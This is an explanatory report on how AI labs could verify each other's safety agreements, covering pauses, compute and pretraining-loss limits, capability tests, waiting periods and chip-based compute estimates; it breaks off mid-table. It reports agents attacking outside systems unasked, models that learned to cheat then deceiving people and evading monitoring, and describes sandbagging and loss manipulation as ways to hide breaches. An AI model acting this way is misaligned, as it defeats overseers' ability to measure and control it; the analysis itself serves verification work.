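# Detecting secret breaches of safety agreements between AI labs

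## What AI labs have promised and what secret defection means

Suppose Lab A and Lab B, two companies that build the most capable AI models, agree that neither will train a stronger one for six months. Lab A's managers know whether their own lab is keeping its word, but they know much less about Lab B. They can read its announcements, try its products and talk to its former employees. However, the computers that would do the forbidden training are in guarded buildings, and from the street, a building where computers are training a new model looks much like one where they are answering customers' questions. If Lab B starts a training run in the second month, Lab A may not find out until the new model goes on sale in the seventh, or it may never find out.

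A safety agreement is a promise between AI labs, or between their governments, to pause, to stay under a limit or to follow a safety standard. Secret defection means knowingly breaking such a promise while appearing to keep it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. No AI labs have signed a binding agreement of this kind with each other, so nobody has yet had to verify one. The available evidence consists of proposals and voluntary steps, most of them from 2026, along with economic theory and experience from older fields such as arms control.

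### Pauses, limits and standards

A pause is a promise to stop some activity for a time, for instance all training of models beyond the strongest one a lab already has. A single training run of that kind breaks the promise, so finding one hidden run is enough to prove a breach. People use the word loosely, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, distinguishes a pause from the "pacing" he wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

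A limit lets work continue up to a threshold, which may be set on the computing power used to train a model or on what the finished model can do. In one respect a limit is harder to check than a pause, because the lab can legitimately keep training with the same staff and machines. An observer has to find out how much training is happening, whereas finding any training would be enough to show that a lab had broken a pause.

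A safety standard governs how a lab works, including which dangers it tests for, who monitors a new model while it trains, and what must happen before staff use it. Most breaches of such a standard are omissions, such as skipping a test or leaving a bad result out of the file, and satellites can't detect them.

A lab secretly defects when it knowingly breaks the terms of an agreement and carries on as if it had not. This excludes open withdrawal, honest mistakes and the use of loopholes. Suppose an agreement limits the size of any single training run. A lab that announces it no longer accepts the limit has withdrawn openly, and its rivals can respond the same day. A lab whose engineers restart a crashed run and forget to add the compute from both parts has exceeded the limit by mistake. If the limit covers only the first stage of training, a lab that puts more compute into the second stage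 is using a loophole, which may defeat the agreement's purpose without breaching its terms.

A breach can move from one of these categories to another. An honest error becomes secret defection when management learns of it and decides to keep quiet, and an outsider who sees only the oversized run cannot tell whether that has happened. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could also breach an agreement before any person at the lab knew. One of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down is an incident in which a swarm of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If agents behaved like this inside a lab bound by an agreement, it would be odd to call the breach defection unless the lab found out and hid it.

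### What a lab does with its computers

AI models run on specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and a single one can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A data centre is a building that houses the chips, hundreds of thousands of them in the largest cases, along with their power supply, cooling and the cables through which they exchange results. People in the field call the computing power used to train and run models "compute". Compute is of interest for verifying agreements because it leaves a physical trail, which ideas and algorithms do not. Somebody has to buy the chips, put up the building and supply it with as much electricity as a city uses.

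Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in a vast body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions slightly better. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as writing code or solving a mathematical problem, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pretraining tends to be one enormous job on which many chips work in sync. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as serving customers, so reinforcement learning is easier to mistake for ordinary business.

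A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed.) Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still a common yardstick, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. So 100,000 of these chips working for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a lab has, and how long it could have used them for a training run, can therefore put an upper bound on the run's size without having seen it.

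Training changes a model, while running it uses the model as it stands. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment the model reads, and running takes about two per parameter for each fragment it writes. A model with one trillion parameters that reads 50 trillion fragments therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Writing one fragment afterwards takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so the training run takes as much computation as writing 150 trillion fragments. A large lab's customers can use that many within months. Because training and running are of comparable size and can use the same chips, a rival that knows only that a lab's machines are busy learns very little about which of the two the lab is doing.

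A lab can also benefit from a model without selling it. Its staff can run the model on the lab's own machines to write software, design experiments and analyse results. This internal use matters more than it used to. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This process, which needs less and less human work, is called recursive self-improvement. A lab that secretly broke a pause could use the forbidden model to speed up its research for months without releasing it publicly, and a release is what its rivals would notice most easily.

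### What exists as of December 2026

The public push for something like a safety agreement grew in July. On July 28, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, which now has 1,171 signatures. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research across all the leading developers. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is not binding, so it creates no commitments to verify. It is still useful evidence, because people who run these companies signed a statement that the tools for pacing the whole frontier (the most capable models of the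 day) do not exist.

Amodei's essay followed in September with a three-step plan. In the first step, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify whether it follows its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support, but Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

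The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thinks the most feasible deal is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. President Trump rejected calls for cooperation with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

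Only the first step of this plan has begun. Anthropic's evaluators, who do the checking, had started work by November. But Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily and can drop it, and Amodei calls on governments to require the same of other companies. The second and third steps remain proposals. In the November essay, Amodei turned parts of the plan into suggestions for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and described some similar voluntary measures at Anthropic.

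The nearest thing to a common promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence".) Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which some later accounts list under its parent, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

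- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

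This is a safety standard, as defined above. It includes no pause or limit, so a signatory could train a model of any size without breaking it. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, so it carries no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

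Who receives the auditor's findings matters more than the missing penalty. The auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for sharing the findings with the other five signatories. Even if a diligent auditor caught a serious lapse at Lab B, Lab A would not learn of it under these terms.

In early December, the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on deadlines for the accord. Each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors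 have no deadline for finishing any work. Rivals and journalists should be able to tell fairly soon whether a company has hired an auditor, but that won't show whether the auditor gets to see anything important.

On 30 November, a few days before those dates were set, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles behind the proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing a threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared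 measure, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal does not set that threshold, name anyone to check compliance or propose a consequence for a breach, so it currently binds no lab, including OpenAI.

Of the three kinds of promise, the labs share only a voluntary standard. A shared limit has only been proposed. The labs have not agreed to a joint pause either, so none of them can yet have secretly defected from one. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a slowdown of its own in August. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) recounts that at a September staff meeting Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rival labs.

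### The prisoner's dilemma of a pause

*Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. According to ABC News, the sources of this pressure include profit, a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China, and the stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of such a situation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The numbers in the table below are invented. Higher numbers are better for the lab concerned, and for now only their order matters.

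| | Lab B pauses | Lab B keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A keeps training** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both labs pause, both gain time for safety work and neither falls behind, an outcome worth 3 to each. If both keep training, the race continues and each gets 1. If only one keeps training, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the lab that paused gets 0.

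If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by training. If Lab B trains, Lab A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by training. Lab A therefore does better by training in both cases. The same is true for Lab B, so both train and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. A promise to pause does not change the numbers in the table, so a lab that secretly trains while the other pauses still gets 4.

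The result changes if each lab can see at once what the other is doing and would resume training as soon as the other did. Neither could then train for long while the other paused, so Lab B would be choosing between a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both train. It would keep the pause out of self-interest.

These payoffs may make the labs too greedy. The people who run them may fear the technology enough to prefer pausing together to winning alone. In that case, the reward for training alone might be 2 instead of 4, below the 3 for a joint pause. Neither lab would then want to cheat a partner who keeps the promise, but neither knows whether it has such a partner. If Lab A believes that Lab B is really pausing with probability p, Lab A's expected payoff is 3p from pausing and 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, from training. Pausing is better only if 3p > 1 + p, which means p must be above one half.

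The threshold rises quickly as pausing alone becomes more harmful. If the lone pauser gets −3 instead of 0, because it loses its customers and its best researchers, Lab A has to be more than 80% sure that Lab B will pause too before pausing makes sense. In general, that probability p has to exceed L / (L + G), where L is what a lab loses by pausing alone instead of racing along with its rival, and G is what it gains by joining a real pause instead of cheating on it. Lab B is making the same calculation about Lab A, and each has reason to worry about the other's worries. Two labs that both want the pause, and would both have kept it, can therefore decide against it even though neither acts in bad faith. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing the July letter, saying it helps establish common knowledge that labs may need ways to coordinate.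 A public statement can do that, but it can't show Lab A what Lab B is currently running on its chips.

The model is crude, and the events of 2026 do not fit it perfectly. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which the table predicts a lab will not do. Amodei doubts that everyone should prefer a joint pause. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing it instead, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If he is right, L is small, and a lab can agree to slow down despite considerable doubt about its rival. With L at a quarter of a point and G at one, Lab A needs to be only 20% sure that Lab B will comply. But Amodei also writes in the same essay that AI is now speeding up its own development. In that case even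 a short head start may compound, so L may be large, and a lab would want much better evidence about its rival before it agreed to slow down.

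## Choosing a limit whose breach can be seen

What two labs agree to limit partly determines how good their evidence about each other can be. A promise never to build a dangerous model covers exactly what people fear, but two honest engineers could disagree about whether a given model breaks it. A promise to put no more than 10^26 FLOP into any training run leaves much less room for dispute, but a lab could keep it and still build a dangerous model.

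In 2026 people have mostly discussed limits on the compute that goes into a model, what the model can do, and how soon a lab may use it for AI research. Other proposals would cap the share of compute a lab uses for capabilities R&D (work that makes models more capable) or set standards for the lab's procedures, but these raise their own auditing problems.

### Training compute

A compute limit applies to the total FLOP in a training run. The lab's job records contain the exact number, and outsiders can estimate it from the lab's chips and electricity use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute limits suited regulators for several years. Labs improved their models mainly by making pretraining bigger, so governments could track the scarce resources to see who was scaling up. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers had derived from earlier runs, also gave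 a rough idea of how good the next model would be.

That link between size and ability has weakened. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit of 10^26 FLOP per run would not have restricted most of Anthropic's releases that year.

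But a lower limit makes a breach harder to rule out by counting chips. At the H100's realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 100,000 chips get through 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so a lab with that many could fit twelve such runs into a year. An outsider who counts the chips correctly learns only that the lab could have broken the limit many times over. Counting chips can rule out a breach only if the limit is higher than anything the lab's machines could have reached in the time available. A limit low enough to affect today's efficient models is far below that, so somebody has to see what the machines were doing.

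### Measured capability

An alternative is to limit what the finished model can do, as measured by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has an internal index, the AECI. Such a score tracks danger more closely than FLOP does because it reflects improvements from every stage of training. But it summarizes many skills, and a model could be unremarkable at most of them and alarmingly capable at one.

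Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but testing an unreleased one requires the lab's cooperation. A lab that wanted to cheat would therefore keep its best model unreleased. On 4 December Anthropic published figures for three internal models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A rival that tested only public models would not have detected the stronger internal model.

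Even with access to a model, inspectors may not be able to tell whether it exceeds a capability limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Labs normally want high scores, but a lab close to a capability limit wants a low one. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers the possibility that companies would make their models underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. It suggests training the model further on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and having automated auditors search the lab's research for signs that staff had trained it to do badly. Both methods seem reasonable, but they require access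 to the model and to the research records.

A lab can also break a capability limit by accident, since it learns the final score only after it has paid for the training. A number that the lab can watch during pretraining would help.

### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss is such a number. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that did come next. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text that the model has not seen before. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so either can be calculated from the other.

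Suppose the test text has three fragments, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, with an average of 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely fragments. A better model might give the same fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for an average loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

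On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began resolving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A limit on loss therefore has to be precise to the second decimal place.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

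In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a vast body of text. He concludes that progress in AI should show up as progress in prediction, and that labs should use perplexity to compare themselves and to set shared safety standards. To get this started, he published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, although this gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. OpenAI calculated the figures on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training.

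Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reprints the central passage, in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects the main current methods of auditing models to work less well by then. He proposes that labs commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. More limits would follow. An industry standard would specify both the first limit and the milestone.

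There may not be much time to write such a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

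Mowshowitz also quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A loss limit would catch those gains to the extent that they improve pretraining. But a limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger starts, because nobody knows beforehand what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

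### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is eager to work on shared measures but has doubts about basing a limit on loss.

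Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't meaningfully compare a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI with a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic. They can compare only how fast each lab's loss is falling, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. The labs also cut text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word, which lowers its loss per fragment. If two models have the same total loss of 12 on a passage, but one lab cuts it into 12 fragments and the other into 15, their average losses per fragment are 1.0 and 0.8, although neither model predicts the passage any better.

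Dividing by the number of characters instead of fragments would remove that difference. A fair comparison would still need a common text, and neither lab is likely to give the other its private code. A trusted third party could keep a secret text and run every lab's pretrained models on it. OpenAI's essays provide for no outside checks, as The Rupture Brief notes, whereas Kaplan brings in evaluators embedded in the labs. Currently, only the lab itself would know if it crossed a common loss limit, because its chips, electricity bill and even its released product could look the same either way.

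A lab can also shift the measured loss. Kaplan mentions that it depends on how the lab organises training and on the format of the test. Under a cap, a cheating lab wants a high loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, imagines a model that gives the letter Z zero probability. Its perplexity would be infinite, however capable it was. A subtler change could also raise the loss enough to hide a breach. Suppose a lab makes its model give one correct fragment in every hundred a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.5. The average loss rises by about 0.085, more than the gap between 0.70 and 0.76. An auditor would notice the spikes in the fragment-by-fragment results, but could not detect them from the average alone.

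Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes afterward. oaoage tabulates Kaplan's figures, which give the loss of several older models alongside their scores on Anthropic's AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
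| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's curve shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

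Kaplan's last objection is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning once they had reached the cap, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earns a high score, including tricks that the designers failed to rule out. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Labs could also spend the time under the cap finding better ways to train, as Lorica reports, and have them ready when the cap was lifted.

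These objections apply more to a limit on loss alone than to Pachocki's proposal, which mentioned perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two labs' positions are therefore closer than the exchange suggests. Neither lab has settled who would take the measurements, which matters more for detecting secret defection than which measures they choose.

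### How much a loss cap would slow progress

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a rough estimate of how much a loss cap would miss. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the pretrained model each was built on, correcting for differences in how the models split up text. He then fitted a linear formula predicting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and its release date. The release-date term estimates how much scores rise each year at the same loss.

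That improvement came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So if the finding carries over, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov got similar results measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture, which should ease the worry that OpenAI tests only on code.

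Ivanov is unsure whether the finding carries over to the leading labs' closed models. The sample is small and leaves out one large model that did not fit on the machine, and the estimate can change considerably if it uses only one lab's models. It also describes labs that were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, labs would move people and chips to whatever was still allowed, so the share of progress that continued would probably be higher. OpenAI's history from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that this share can be close to 100%. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026, so a cap might slow labs more now than it would have in 2024.

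### Waiting before a new model may help build the next

Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement instead restricts what a lab does with a new model. He wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to its pledge as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the model may be used immediately for safety and security work, and Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

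A waiting period targets the process that many people at the labs fear most, in which AI might speed up its own development, but a short wait does not slow it much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of this process. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on a model of a process nobody has yet observed, but they are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might add. Häggström finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

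The AI Futures Project has a stricter version, in which labs may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago. The project expects the delay to slow progress most if AI turns out to accelerate its own development very quickly, which is also the most dangerous case. The public would probably get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it for AI research.

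A breach of the waiting period would be almost invisible from the street. The lab would need no new building or chips, and its researchers would be at their desks as usual, with a better assistant. The evidence would be inside, in three records:

- the date on which training ended, from the saved copies of the model;
- the test results that decide whether the model counts as an advance on the frontier;
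- a usage log that shows which model handled each request, who sent it and for which project.

If a coding agent running on the new model wrote part of the next model's training software on day six, an auditor should be able to detect it from the usage log and the code history together, but could not from the release date alone.

Each of these records can be disputed. A lab could declare training finished and start the wait, then keep "polishing" the model for two more weeks. It could use a half-trained copy for research before training ends, which the 14-day pledge does not clearly cover. Or it could label capabilities work as safety work, which has no wait. The AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to judge whether what a model did was AI research. It thinks this is doable with some practice, and would drop exemptions, even for safety work, if they made the rule too complicated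 or too easy to exploit.

A longer wait between the end of a model's training and its use in AI research is easier to check. If the wait is 14 days, starting three days early looks much like a mistake about when training ended, and the breach is over before most audits would begin. If it is nine months, any substantial use of a recent model in AI research is a breach, whatever the exact date. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, as Parekh reports. This postponement is even easier to check for anyone who can see the job records, because one large pretraining job in December would show that Anthropic had broken it.

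### Easy to check or close to the risk

A more ambitious idea is to limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could require each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk. The 1% figure comes from an example with three frontier companies, 18 months of rapid progress and a total risk of about 40%. A risk limit would reward a lab for anything that makes its work safer, including a switch to slower but safer methods, while a compute cap treats careful and careless labs alike.

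A breach of a risk limit is also the hardest to detect. If one assessor puts the monthly risk at 0.8% and another at 1.5%, no log file can show who is right. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and concedes that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased. It therefore prefers to start with simple rules and move towards risk limits as the assessors get better.

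That order makes sense for labs that distrust each other. Rivals with no access to one another's premises can at best check a high compute limit. If they host evaluators who can report a breach to the other labs, they can also set a limit on loss, capability or internal use. The grades below are rough.

| Limit | Where the evidence is | Breach as seen from outside | Ease of checking | Closeness to the risk |
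|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Job records; also chips and power use | More machines than the limit can explain, if the limit is high | Fairly easy for a high limit, hard for a low one | Weak, and getting weaker |
| Pretraining loss | The pretrained model and the test text | Nothing | Moderate with a common secret test and an inside tester | Partial; misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | The finished model | An unexpectedly strong release, perhaps months later | Moderate with access; sandbagging is a problem | Fairly close |
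| Wait before use in AI research | Training dates, test results and usage logs | Nothing, or faster progress later | Hard; easier if the wait is long | Close to recursive self-improvement, but short waits do little |
| Estimated risk | Assessors' judgement of the whole lab | Nothing | Very hard | Closest |

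## Estimating a rival's compute from chip purchases and cloud contracts

Lab B can keep its job records private, but it has to get its chips from a supplier. Most companies that sell or rent out AI chips are publicly traded and report their revenue every quarter. Lab A can estimate Lab B's capacity by working out how much of that revenue came from Lab B, or by converting Lab B's spending on computing into a number of chips.

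The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such estimates and explains its methods. A rival lab could probably do somewhat better, since it buys from the same suppliers and knows their current prices.

### From a chip maker's revenue to a lab's chips

The supply-side estimate starts with how many chips the chip maker has sold. Nvidia does not regularly publish this number, but it reports its revenue from AI computing hardware, and its executives tell investors roughly how that revenue divides between generations of chips. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of this revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation, meaning the H100 and its update, the H200. At about $30,000 a chip, that comes to 4.2 million chips. The price is the uncertain part of this calculation, since press and analyst reports from 2024 alone put an H100 anywhere between $20,000 and $40,000.

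Google's in-house chip, the TPU, has no market price. Google designs it and the chip company Broadcom gets it made, so the evidence is in Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. Roughly 65% of that came from custom chips, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of the custom chip revenue, or about $12 billion. To convert this revenue into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the parts and applying Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for 1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. There is some evidence for each of these inputs, but an error in any of them causes an error in the chip count.

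Analysts next work out who bought the chips. Chip makers seldom name their customers, so analysts compare the chip makers' sales with the customers' accounts. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025, from $52 billion to just over $90 billion. If its spending on TPUs grew at the same rate, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion, which agrees with the figure from Broadcom.

Company disclosures and outside reports sometimes agree closely. The Chinese chip maker Cambricon disclosed that a single customer provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. Most observers think this was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and separate reports said ByteDance bought about 20,000 of Cambricon's roughly 25,000 AI chips, or 80%. Estimates for Huawei, a much bigger Chinese supplier, vary more. The US Commerce Department put its 2025 AI chip output at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at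 about 800,000, though the lower figure may leave out chips with foreign parts.

Knowing who owns the chips is still not enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and all of them except Meta run large cloud businesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company, so a lab could use a million chips and barely appear in those figures.

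For a lab that rents, the spending side is more direct:

H100-equivalents = yearly cloud spending / (price per H100-equivalent per hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies this to Anthropic at the end of 2024. The news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising throughout, Epoch AI estimates an annual rate of $3.58 billion at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-hour, this gives 3.58 × 10^9 / (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000.

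Suppliers' filings can confirm or correct such press reports. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 attributes a meaningful share of Nvidia's revenue to "one AI research and deployment company" that rented computing power from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself.

Finally, the analyst converts the chips into a common unit. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, while the newest TPU counts as about 2.3. A million chips can therefore equal 660,000 H100s or about 2.3 million, depending on the type. The conversion ignores memory and networking, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may train a model at rather different speeds.

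### Estimates for five American labs

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute available to individual labs at the end of 2025, including compute for both research and serving customers.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
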